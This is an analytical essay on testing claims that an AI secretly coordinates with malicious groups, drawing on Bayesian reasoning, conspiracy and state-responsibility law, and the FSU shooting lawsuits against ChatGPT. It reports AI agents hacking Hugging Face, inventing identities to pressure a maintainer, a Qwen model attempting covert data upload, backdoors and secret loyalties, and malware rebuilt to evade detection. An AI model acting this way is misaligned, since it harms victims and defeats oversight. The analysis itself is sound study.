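# Evaluating claims that an AI system is covertly coordinating with a malicious human group

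## What such a claim says and how it can be wrong

A claim of covert coordination is a claim that an AI system and a malicious human group are secretly working together. The group may be a ransomware gang, an extremist organisation or a hostile state's intelligence service. Two developments of 2025 and 2026 lend such claims some plausibility. Hackers and spies began to run much of their work through commercial AI systems, and AI systems under test broke into outside organisations that nobody had told them to attack. By late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed such break-ins, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). Neither development shows that an AI has joined a malicious group, though someone who hears of both could easily suppose so.

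### The four parts of the claim

The claim that an AI is secretly working with a human group has four parts: an AI system took part in the events, that particular group took part, the two coordinated, and they hid their coordination. Investigators establish each part by different means, and establishing one does little to establish the next.

Investigators often have to infer whether an AI took part at all. In September 2026 a ransomware group called 3AM attacked a group of British schools, and the security company Bitdefender used the timing of the commands to work out which steps a machine had probably written. One command ran, ran again unchanged 41 seconds later, and ran with a small change 49 seconds after that. A complete rewrite followed 47 seconds later. A person would normally need longer for a rewrite than for a small correction, so the researchers attributed those steps to an AI.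 Other, simpler commands came two to sixteen minutes apart, which fits a person reading the output and thinking (Infosecurity Magazine, *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate*, 2026). The reasoning is good, but a person pasting from prepared scripts could produce the same timing.

Naming the group requires attribution, which means judging who or what is responsible for an act. Analysts used to take skilled work as a sign of a well-funded state. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), sophistication is no longer a reliable signal, because AI now gives lone operators abilities that once took a team. Human mistakes can still help with attribution. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (2026) reports that the security company Sophos found prompts in Russian and stray Cyrillic keystrokes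 while studying a ransomware gang it calls GOLD OGRE. Those clues point to a language, but many groups share it.

A case from December 2026 shows how much these first two parts can differ. According to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, US officials suspected hackers linked to China of using an AI hacking tool named ARTEX to breach government systems, including networks that the CIA and FBI use. The FBI had issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November, but according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*, it did not publicly connect the tool to those breaches or attribute them to China. Microsoft had separately reported that a China-aligned group was using ARTEX, but this does not show whether the same group was behind the breaches. The tool is open source, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles exposed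 on the internet, so finding it on a victim's network narrows the list of suspects very little.

Coordination, the third part of the claim, means that both parties adjust their conduct to each other under a shared plan, whether they agree to it openly or tacitly. Getting a system to do work is not enough. GOLD OGRE's AI agents, for example, did not share their operators' plan, because the operators had to deceive them about it by saying that the break-ins were authorised security tests.

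The fourth part, concealment, requires that the AI system helped hide the joint work from people entitled to know about it, such as its developer. The group's own secrecy does not establish this. Criminals routinely hide from the police, and GOLD OGRE also hid its purpose from the AI. A gap in a log does not establish it either, since logs can go missing for ordinary reasons.

The claim is true only if all four parts are true, so it is less likely than any one of them. Suppose an analyst is 90 per cent sure that an AI took part, 80 per cent sure of the group if so, 30 per cent sure of coordination given both, and 50 per cent sure of concealment given the rest. The probability of the claim is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 11 per cent, even though the first two parts are likely.

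### Models, instances, agents and their records

"The AI" in such a claim can mean a model, an instance or an agent. A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, adjusted through training to produce useful text. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and memory. Thousands of instances can run from the same weights at once, but what one reads doesn't reach the others unless some channel connects them. An AI agent is a model with a goal and with tools for acting on the world, such as a web browser, passwords or the ability to run code. An agent takes a step, observes the result and chooses the next step (Live Science, *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*), whereas a plain chatbot only returns text.

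The distinction matters when assigning blame. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that, of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in a hacking test in July 2026, about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Saying "the model" did it would also blame thousands of instances that took no part. But if someone has tampered with the weights, every copy made from them has the fault.

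An agent receives instructions from four sources. The developer, the company that trains the model, shapes its behaviour in training and sets standing rules. The operator, who builds a product or workflow on the model, adds instructions that users may never see. The user types requests. The agent also reads web pages, emails and files, where a stranger may have planted commands, an attack called prompt injection. One person can fill several of these roles. Cisco Talos, a security research group, recovered the files of a French-speaking criminal who had written a standing instruction file for an AI coding assistant. The criminal had also approved 121 command patterns in advance so that the assistant could harvest passwords with few interruptions. Talos found no conversation between the criminal and the assistant, and the instruction file is the best evidence of who intended what.

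Different parties hold records of most of this activity. AI companies hold provider logs, which record accounts, prompts, outputs and tool calls. Coding assistants also leave prompt logs on the user's own machine, where Talos found much of its material. Sophos recovered GOLD OGRE's instructions from traces of a coding assistant called Cursor. Victims have logs of their own networks, which show commands arriving but seldom what produced them.

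Each set has gaps. A group can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and run it on its own computers, leaving no records with any provider. If a group uses a stolen API key, the password that lets a program use a commercial model, the account records point to the victim of the theft, and an investigator who relied on the account name alone would accuse the wrong party. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft collective, who used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

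### Rival explanations

Seven other explanations can leave the same facts on the surface, namely an AI system, a malicious group and some trace that joins them.

- Ordinary use: the group gets work out of the AI as any customer might, with or without deceiving it. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, and found that they had used leading AI systems to make bombs more lethal and to study failed attacks.
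- Hijacking: outsiders take over an AI system that somebody else has deployed. Symantec caught an attack agent built to seek out strangers' exposed AI systems and run on them, which passes the cost to the owner and hides the attacker, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes.
- A secret loyalty: training has given the model a disposition to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing it. The researchers behind *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) trained models to have one, set off by a private trigger.
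- The AI acting on its own: no outside group is involved. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent invented online identities to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, as reported by Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*. Anyone who saw only the accounts could have taken them for a group of people.
- Coincidence: two parties leave matching traces without any arrangement. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models, during a test, had reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view.
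- A human posing as an AI: a gang member might, for instance, write threats to a victim in the character of a rogue machine. No documented case has come to light. The nearest thing is the 3AM attack, in which a person and an AI seem to have taken turns within one intrusion.
- A false or mistaken report: the events did not happen as described, or a test produced the behaviour that its authors thought they had discovered.

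These can combine. If a gang runs its attacks through a stolen key, it is using the model in an ordinary way, but the account holder will still look guilty.

A dispute over Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows how hard it can be to choose among competing explanations. Cohere, a Canadian competitor, asked a Qwen model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model ruled out external tools in its written reasoning, then tried to send a test file to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. Cohere's sealed test environment blocked the attempt. A secret loyalty would explain this, but so would a habit from training if the practice environments routinely stored files on Alibaba's servers. Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. Critics said the report might also be mistaken, because in some tests Cohere had supplied the beginning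 of a network command and let the model complete it. Cohere replied that the original attempt had come without such help and published the raw records, according to International Business Times UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*. Cohere put the frequency at fewer than one in 100,000 actions, but a loyalty with a narrow trigger would also appear rarely.

Something similar to a secret loyalty can be planted in a model. Microsoft researchers made an agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared, such as a change of date, by altering fewer than ten seldom-active neurons in its model. The agent behaved normally in standard safety tests. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Such a demonstration makes a secret loyalty a possible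 explanation in a given case, but an investigator can't infer from it whether that explanation is right.

### Confirmed cases up to December 2026

A search of news coverage up to 5 December 2026 found no publicly confirmed case that meets all four parts. If officials are right about the suspected ARTEX breaches, they are a case of hackers using a tool. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did coordinate, but with one another. In one of the most automated operations that Anthropic disrupted, a Russian espionage actor used AI agents that rebuilt its malware each time a security product detected it, until the detection stopped. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the workflows. But across the operations Anthropic disrupted, people set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole, and Anthropic presents these operations as misuse of its models.

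Prosecutors in Florida have come closest to treating an AI as an accomplice. In April 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT over a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. He said chat logs show that the chatbot advised the gunman on weapons, ammunition, and when and where he would find the most victims. His prosecutors told him they would charge a person who had done this with murder. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had given factual responses available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Florida’s attorney general launches criminal probe into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). The accusation concerns advice to one man, with no group involved, and Uthmeier did not allege that the chatbot had hidden anything.

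The significance of the empty result is debatable. Successful concealment would keep a case out of the news, so a lack of reports is weaker evidence here than it would be for events that are hard to hide, such as earthquakes. But security companies and AI providers read large quantities of criminals' prompts and logs in 2026, and they kept reporting criminals using AI, rather than AI covertly coordinating with them. This supports a low but nonzero starting estimate that such a claim is true.

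### Prior odds and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine a starting estimate with new evidence. In its simplest form it works with odds, the chance that a claim is true set against the chance that it is false, so that odds of 1 to 4 are a probability of 20 per cent:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before considering the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

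Suppose a dangerous fire breaks out in a home on about one evening in 10,000. The smoke alarm sounds on 95 per cent of evenings with a fire, and toast or steam sets it off on 1 per cent of the others. The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 1 = 95, so when the alarm sounds, the odds of a fire rise from about 1:10,000 to about 1:105. The alarm is strong evidence of a fire, but a fire is still unlikely because false alarms are much more common than fires.

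Now suppose the householder also smells burning. Multiplying by a second large ratio would be a mistake, because burnt toast explains both the smell and the alarm. Each new ratio has to take account of the evidence already counted. The same applies to five news reports that all rely on one anonymous official.

A likelihood ratio can also change over time. Skilled hacking used to be strong evidence for a state over a lone criminal. Once lone criminals can do it with AI, the ratio falls towards 1, and evidence with a ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds. Evidence from tests for secret loyalties can be similarly uninformative. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, a manual check found the trained behaviour in 40 per cent of 20 outputs from the smallest model. But a model of the same size without that training gave loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts 70 per cent of the time,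 so such an answer alone is no reason to suspect a secret loyalty.

The claim can be false in seven ways, one for each rival explanation. The probability of the evidence if the claim is false is therefore an average over the seven rivals, each weighted by how likely it is when the claim is false. A common rival that predicts the evidence well dominates this average. Suppose that ordinary use accounts for 90 per cent of the cases in which the claim is false, and that it would produce a certain log entry half the time. The entry then has a probability of at least 0.45 if the claim is false, whatever the other six rivals contribute, so its likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.45, or about 2.2. Ruling out hijacking, coincidence and every other rare explanation would barely change this limit.

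## Contact, use, direction and coordination

A malicious group that only uses an AI system leaves many of the same records as a group coordinating with one would. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs definitions narrow enough that evidence can meet one without meeting another.

| Relation | Definition | Would establish it | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Any exchange between an AI system and a member of the group, whatever its content or purpose | A logged conversation, with proof that a member controlled the account | An account in a member's name that someone else may have used |
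| Use | The group gets work out of the AI as any customer might, with or without deceiving it | Requests, the outputs that answered them, and signs that the group relied on those outputs | Possession of the tool, or a conversation about something unrelated |
| Direction | One party decides what the other does in a particular operation | Instructions for that operation, or approval of its steps as it went along | Having built, paid for or equipped the other party |
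| Coordination | Both parties adjust their conduct to each other under a shared plan, agreed openly or tacitly | Exchanges that settle a plan, or mutual adjustments that make little sense without one | Common interests, similar timing, or help from a party that does not know the plan |

A gang member who asks a chatbot for a pasta recipe has made contact with it. If he asks it to translate a ransom note, he is using it. If he tells an agent to break into a named hospital's network, he is both using and directing it. An agent with money could also direct a person by hiring them online and telling them what to do.

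Direction and coordination are the hardest of these categories to tell apart. An agent that delays its attack until the gang's negotiator is ready may be coordinating with the gang, but if the gang told it to wait, it was following an instruction. Evidence of coordination has to include adjustments by the AI that nobody ordered.

### Who directed the act

International courts have had to decide when a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group it supports. The leading case is *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), decided by the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that even decisive support of this kind, including help with planning and choosing targets, did not by itself make the United States responsible for the contras' abuses.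 It would have needed "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses happened. The court did hold the United States responsible for its own acts, such as arming the contras and mining Nicaraguan harbours.

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test in *Tadić* (1999), where it had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international. The answer depended on Yugoslavia's relationship with the Bosnian Serb army. The appeals judges required only "overall control", meaning that the state must equip or finance the force and also help to organise or plan its general military activity, but need not order each operation. They kept a stricter rule for lone individuals and loosely organised groups, under which the state must have given specific instructions for the act or publicly endorsed it afterwards.

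In its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice kept effective control, rather than overall control, as the test of state responsibility. The court allowed that overall control might help to classify a war as international, but found that the link it required between a state and other people's acts was too weak to make the state responsible for them. The court did not hold Serbia responsible for committing the genocide at Srebrenica, but found that Serbia had broken its separate duty to prevent it.

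The choice of test can change the answer in an AI case. Suppose a gang gives an agent stolen passwords, pays for its computing and tells it to make money, and the agent breaks into a hospital. By analogy with overall control, the gang directed the break-in because it equipped the agent and set its general aim. Under effective control, an investigator would need evidence that the gang gave an instruction about the hospital or approved steps during the intrusion. The stricter test fits better here, because saying that a group directed an AI's attack implies that the group decided on that attack.

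The analogy is limited because the contras were people who could have refused, whereas a court may treat an agent as the gang's equipment. Even if an investigator finds that the gang did not choose the hospital, the gang may still be to blame for running the agent.

### When conduct amounts to an agreement

Criminal conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime, made with the intent that the crime take place. Many American statutes also require an act that furthers the plan. The agreement can be unspoken, and a jury may infer it from what people did.

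Two Supreme Court cases about suppliers come close to the position of an AI company or its product. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the court cleared people who had sold sugar, yeast and cans that ended up with illegal distillers. The sellers had not joined the distillers' conspiracy, because the evidence did not show that they knew of it. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the court upheld the conviction of a drug company that had sold a doctor far more morphine than a lawful practice could use and had encouraged large orders with discounts. The court found that the company knew about the doctor's illegal trade and had adopted it as its own. A chatbot that answers a criminal's questions without recognising their purpose is in the position of the sugar seller. It would come closer to the drug company if it recognised the purpose and then encouraged the crime.

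Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 US election, had to define coordination because American criminal law has no settled meaning for it. Under the definition in his 2019 report, coordination required an agreement, tacit or express. It was not enough for two sides to act in response to each other's actions or interests.

On 27 July 2016, Donald Trump said publicly that he hoped Russia would find emails missing from Hillary Clinton's server. Within about five hours, Russian military intelligence officers tried for the first time to break into Clinton's personal office. The hackers may well have been responding to Trump, but they could have done so without an agreement, which the Mueller report's definition of coordination requires. The investigation did not establish that the Trump campaign had conspired or coordinated with the Russian government.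 The report also states that failing to establish a fact does not mean there was no evidence for it.

American courts face the same problem in antitrust cases when competitors behave alike. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused the regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court held that parallel conduct and a bare assertion of conspiracy were not enough for the lawsuit to proceed. Each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory and could expect its neighbours to do the same. The customers needed to allege facts that suggested an agreement rather than separate decisions. Courts look for "plus factors", such as private communications, or conduct that would have been against a company's interest unless the others had promised to do the same.

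*Twombly* concerns what a lawsuit must allege before it can proceed. That is a low bar, but parallel conduct alone does not meet it. An AI system's conduct can often parallel a group's for innocent reasons. If a gang and an AI agent attack the same company in the same week, both may have read the same public notice of a flaw in its software. An investigator would want a plus factor, such as the agent leaving a way into the company's systems that did not serve the agent's own purposes and that only the gang knew how to find.

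These tests are arguably too narrow for public safety, since an AI that reliably responds to a gang's needs could do as much harm without an agreement as with one. That is a good reason to restrict such a system, even without proof of a conspiracy. But it does not show that the AI is secretly working with the gang, and the remedy may differ. A company can fix a too-helpful product by changing how it answers, whereas an AI with a plan of its own might work around the change.

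### Whether an AI can be party to an agreement

No AI system can be tried for conspiracy today, because the law treats software as property, not a person. Companies are legal persons and can conspire through their employees. But an investigator usually wants to know what happened, and whether an AI can agree in the ordinary sense is a separate question from whether a prosecutor can charge it. The argument that an AI can agree rests on four premises and faces an objection about intent.

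**A party to an agreement must be able to hold a plan.** This means representing a goal, choosing steps towards it and continuing when a step fails. AI agents do this routinely. An agent can hold a plan even if the goal came from whoever wrote the prompt, just as a hired getaway driver can be a conspirator even though someone else set the goal.

**A party to a plan knows which plan it is joining.** An AI often doesn't, because criminals lie to it, as GOLD OGRE did. An agent that refuses an honest request but accepts a disguised one has not agreed to the crime.

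**Each party's commitment depends on the other's.** People who agree to rob a bank each go ahead partly because the others will. An AI agent can also act on this kind of condition. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged messages and worked together, which is evidence of this ability, though they were copies of the same model. It is much less clear whether an agent would keep such a bargain with human criminals.

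**The agreement lasts long enough to govern what the parties do later.** An instance's working memory normally ends with its task. If a gang member reaches an understanding with a chatbot on Monday, the instance that answers on Tuesday has no record of it unless it was passed on through a stored memory, a file or the conversation itself. An investigator can often check whether it was.

The main objection is that all of this leaves out intent. Conspirators must intend to agree and intend the crime to happen. Critics argue that a language model produces words of agreement because its training made them likely, with no intent behind them. They are right that the words are weak evidence. Madison Askins's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed by a woman wounded in the Florida State University shooting, describes how chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear. It quotes OpenAI's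 admission that an update to GPT-4o had made the model's answers too supportive and disingenuous. If a model tends to say yes to nearly everyone, saying yes to a criminal is poor evidence of an actual agreement.

A defender of the claim can answer that investigators do not have to settle what a model intends. They can test what it does:

- Two-way adjustment. The AI changes its conduct when the group's situation changes, without an instruction to do so, and the group changes its own conduct in return.
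- Persistence. The AI takes up the plan again after an interruption or a setback when nobody has repeated the request.
- Concealment. The AI gives its developer a false account of the work, and nobody told it to.

Economists have run a test of this kind on simpler software. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues put pricing programs into a simulated market. The programs had no instruction to collude and no means of communicating, yet they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and both then gradually raised their prices again. The researchers could identify this pattern of punishment and reconciliation without deciding what the programs intended. However, they controlled everything in a small artificial market,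 and an investigator looking into a real gang will not have that control.

The reply makes the claim testable, but each test is weak alone. A thermostat adjusts to a room, a scheduled backup persists, and an agent will delete logs if its operator tells it to. All three behaviours together, with no instruction behind them, would be hard to explain as ordinary use. They could still come from a secret loyalty trained into the model, in which case the people who trained it made the agreement and the model carried it out. So an AI can probably be party to an agreement in the sense that matters to an investigator, but a friendly conversation is almost no evidence that it has joined one.

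Conspiracy law may not cover someone who intends to conspire with a chatbot and believes it has agreed. Under the traditional rule, a person who plots only with an undercover officer has not committed conspiracy, because the officer never meant to carry out the plan. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, requires only that the accused agreed, but it still refers to agreeing with another person, and a chatbot might not legally count as one.

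### Which AI the claim accuses

A claim about every copy of a model needs evidence about training or tampering, because an agreement with a single instance covers only what that instance does. A deployed agent or product adds instructions, stored memories, filters and tools to the model. The people in the company can conspire as people in any other organisation can.

Mistakes arise when people use evidence about one of these to accuse another. If a bare model refuses a criminal's question in a researcher's test, the chatbot may still have answered the criminal, because it may have had different instructions and a memory of earlier conversations. Askins's complaint distinguishes the model from the chatbot, describing language models as the computational components of ChatGPT, whose answers also depend on system instructions and memory features. Evidence about a company can also be misapplied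 to its model. A company's contract with an army is evidence about its customers, and gives no reason to think that a copy of its model has secretly taken the army's side.

It is especially easy to attribute knowledge to the wrong party. An AI instance can have a message in its working memory that no employee has read. In other cases, employees do know something. In February 2026, a shooting in British Columbia killed eight people. OpenAI's systems had flagged the alleged attacker's account months earlier, and staff considered telling the police but decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation described in Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*. What the staff knew is relevant to whether they should have acted, but it is not evidence that the company or its chatbot shared the attacker's plan.

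### The Florida State University shooting

The shooting that led to Florida's criminal investigation of ChatGPT is unusually well documented. Prosecutors accuse Phoenix Ikner, a Florida State University student, of killing Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales and wounding at least five other people on the university's Tallahassee campus on 17 April 2025. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court in May 2026. Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT took part in discussions that "amounted to it co-conspiring" with Ikner.

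Contact is easy to prove. Waagmeester (2026) reports in *Alleged FSU shooter was ‘co-conspiring’ with ChatGPT, new lawsuit alleges* that the Florida Phoenix, a news site, reviewed 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT, the last sent minutes before the shooting. Court records list more than 16,000 interactions, according to Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting* (2026). The difference hardly matters, because a single message is enough to prove contact.

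The evidence of use is also strong. Joshi's complaint alleges that ChatGPT identified Ikner's guns and ammunition from photographs, told him that his Glock pistol had no safety, and explained how to load and fire a shotgun shortly before he began shooting. According to FOX 35's *ChatGPT lawsuit* (2026), it was still unclear when the suit began how far, if at all, the answers changed what he did. Investigators had not publicly detailed the full scope of the conversations. According to the complaint, the shotgun failed to fire, and he went back to his car for the pistol.

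Saying that a chatbot "advised" someone can suggest that it directed him. An NBC editor wrote that ChatGPT had advised Ikner that a shooting would get more attention if it involved several children. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) objects that the chatbot seems to have given neutral information in answer to questions that were not obviously murderous. Even if ChatGPT did advise him, advice leaves the decision with the person who receives it. The published allegations are that Ikner asked questions and ChatGPT answered them. They do not include ChatGPT choosing the campus or the date, or telling him to attack, so they fall far short of effective control.

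The case for coordination is weaker still, and the lawsuit undermines it. The same complaint that uses the word "co-conspiring" alleges that ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots", or that OpenAI never designed it to recognise the threat. If ChatGPT failed to work out what Ikner was planning, it could not have agreed to the plan. Joshi's lawyer Bakari Sellers told reporters that Ikner had used OpenAI and ChatGPT "as his co-conspirator", then added that he had "utilized it as a resource to carry out mass murder". The second phrase describes use, and the legal claims against OpenAI fit that description. Waagmeester lists negligence, gross negligence, defective design and wrongful death, but not conspiracy.

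The behavioural tests give the same result. Hours before the attack, Ikner reportedly asked ChatGPT how the country would react to a shooting at the university. ChatGPT described news coverage, vigils and a renewed argument over gun policy, according to Observer Local News. That may be a dreadful answer to give such a user, but it contains no proposal and no sign of a joint plan. The complaint also accuses the company of hiding the product's dangers from the public, but that is not evidence that the chatbot concealed a plot with Ikner.

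James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, relies on a different theory when he compares ChatGPT to a person facing a murder charge. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites a Florida law under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. Aiding does not require an agreement, so this theory avoids the hardest part of a conspiracy case, but the helper must intend the crime. A shop assistant who explains how to load a shotgun without knowing what the customer is planning is not a murderer. Uthmeier's comparison therefore depends on how much his imaginary person would have understood.

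That is also what the two sides dispute. Joshi's complaint argues that the conversations, taken together, would have alerted "any thinking human". Reason looks at what the questions appeared to be about. Both could be right if each question looked harmless on its own but the conversations together did not. In that case, it matters whether the instance that answered on 17 April could draw on the earlier conversations. Askins's complaint states that OpenAI introduced a memory feature around 2024 and turned it on by default. OpenAI's records could show whether it was on for this account and what it had stored.

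OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT gave factual, publicly available answers, and says it gave the police information about the account after the shooting. In court it has argued that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it added that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product at all (Field, 2026). A court could accept OpenAI's account of what it knew, along with the account of the conversations in the lawsuit's strongest passage, and still have to decide whether OpenAI should have built a system that would notice what those conversations contained. A party can be at fault for failing to prevent a crime it did not help to plan, as in the 2007 ruling on Serbia.

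The federal lawsuits were unresolved in late November. Joshi had answered OpenAI's free-speech defence in October (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*), and other victims had also sued. On 25 November, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the company had asked the court to dismiss several amended suits, arguing that established law does not recognise such claims.

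Florida separately filed a civil suit in June accusing OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. In September Uthmeier asked the state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, as Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* describes. News reports up to 5 December mention no criminal charges against the company. When Uthmeier opened the criminal investigation, he was unsure whether OpenAI was criminally liable and planned to look at who at the company "knew what, designed what, or should have done what", Michigan Public reports.

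Ikner was one user, not a group, so even proof that ChatGPT had agreed to help him would not show an AI working with a malicious organisation. His murder trial is due to begin on 8 June 2027. His lawyers have asked the state to hand over its evidence from the OpenAI investigation, including anything that might help his defence, and the two sides argued over evidence in court on 1 December, according to WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing*.

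## What a record of contacts can show

Proof that a gang and an AI system were in touch is not enough to show that they were probably partners. Partners communicate, but people also often communicate without being partners, so a partnership can still be very unlikely even when contact is proved. A bank robber has talked to his accomplice, but he has also talked to his landlord, his dentist and the man who sold him his car.

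### How far a contact moves the odds

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the odds that a public chatbot is secretly coordinating with a certain gang are 1 to 10,000 before any evidence comes in. If they are coordinating, the probability that they have been in contact is close to 1. If they are not coordinating, gang members may still have used the chatbot. If the gang has 20 members, and each independently has a 14 per cent chance of having tried it, the probability that at least one did is 1 − 0.86²⁰, or about 95 per cent. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1 ÷ 0.95, or 1.05, so a record of contact raises the odds only slightly, to about 1 to 9,500.

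The result is different for a closed system, such as a model a laboratory keeps for its own staff. If the chance of innocent contact is 1 per cent, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100, and the same starting odds rise to 1 to 100. That is a good reason to investigate, although the claim is still about 99 per cent likely to be false. The calculation also has to allow for malicious contact without coordination. If there is a further 4 per cent chance that the gang got in with a stolen password, the ratio falls to 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 and the odds to 1 to 500.

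Two parties can hardly coordinate without some exchange between them, so proof that the group never reached the system would all but rule out the claim. Contact is therefore worth checking early, even though confirming it proves little.

Large numbers of contacts can mislead as well. Someone who finds a chatbot useful goes back to it, so forty conversations are not forty separate pieces of evidence. An investigator who checks every member of a gang against every AI product over several years will also find links, whether or not an AI is coordinating with the gang. To judge those links, the investigator needs to know how many the same search would find for a gang that nobody suspects of such coordination.

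### Contacts that carry more weight

Some patterns of contact are harder to explain without coordination. For example, the group may contact the system far more often than other users do. The comparison has to be with people who do similar work with similar tools, because a single coding agent can send thousands of requests in a day.

Who starts the conversations also matters. A chatbot normally replies to messages, so a record in which the gang always writes first fits ordinary use. If the AI system started conversations, and no scheduled task or notification setting explained them, ordinary use would be a much worse explanation.

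Specialised content is fairly weak evidence of coordination, since hackers would ask an AI about hacking whether or not they were coordinating with it. Stronger evidence would be content that only partners need, such as an agreement about who will act first or what each will do if the other fails.

Contacts can coincide with attacks by chance. A gang that uses a chatbot on 24 days out of 30 has an 80 per cent chance of using it on the day of any given attack, even if its use is unrelated to the attacks. Timing is more informative when contacts are rare and cluster around operations, or when they move after the gang postpones an attack.

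Concealment is stronger evidence of coordination when it is selective. A false name on a gang member's chatbot account means little. But if an AI agent summarizes its work for its developer and leaves out only its exchanges with the gang, the omission needs an explanation.

### Iraq and al-Qaeda before the war

When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, one reason American leaders gave was that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, had ties to al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's jihadist network, which had carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001. The case is a good historical test of inferring coordination from contact, because the invasion gave investigators access to the regime's files and many of its officials.

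In January 2003 the CIA counted at least eight direct meetings between senior Iraqis and top al-Qaeda operatives since the early 1990s, all based on sources it considered reliable. Less reliable sources described several dozen more, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006). In most cases the CIA could confirm only that a meeting had happened, and did not know what the participants had discussed.

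Richard Clarke, who had run counterterrorism at the White House, wrote that he would be startled if Iraqi and al-Qaeda agents had never talked, since intelligence agents talk to each other as part of their work. If he was right, contact alone had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

The CIA's analysts looked at four indicators (contacts, training, safe haven and operational cooperation) and did not treat the meetings as proof of an alliance. They concluded that Iraq and al-Qaeda resembled "two independent actors trying to exploit each other". George Tenet, the CIA's director, told the Senate committee in September 2002 that al-Qaeda had reportedly suggested joint operations to Iraq, but that the agency could not establish that Iraq had accepted or followed up any of these suggestions. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had written in July that compelling evidence of direct cooperation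 was lacking, despite many anecdotes.

One CIA paper described its approach in June 2002 as "purposefully aggressive in seeking to draw connections", so a careful reader could make allowances. A senior manager had asked the analysts what they could come up with if they stretched the evidence to the maximum. A search of this kind will find connections between almost any two organisations in the same region, so each connection it finds carries less weight.

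Two leads seemed to connect Iraq to the September 11 attacks. One came from a single Czech source, who said that Mohamed Atta, one of the hijackers, had met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague on 9 April 2001. The source identified Atta only after his photograph had appeared in media worldwide, about five months after the supposed meeting. The FBI later found that Atta had checked out of a Virginia hotel on 4 April and rented a flat in Florida on 11 April. Between those dates, someone had used his mobile phone to call Florida numbers. The Senate committee concluded that the meeting never took place.

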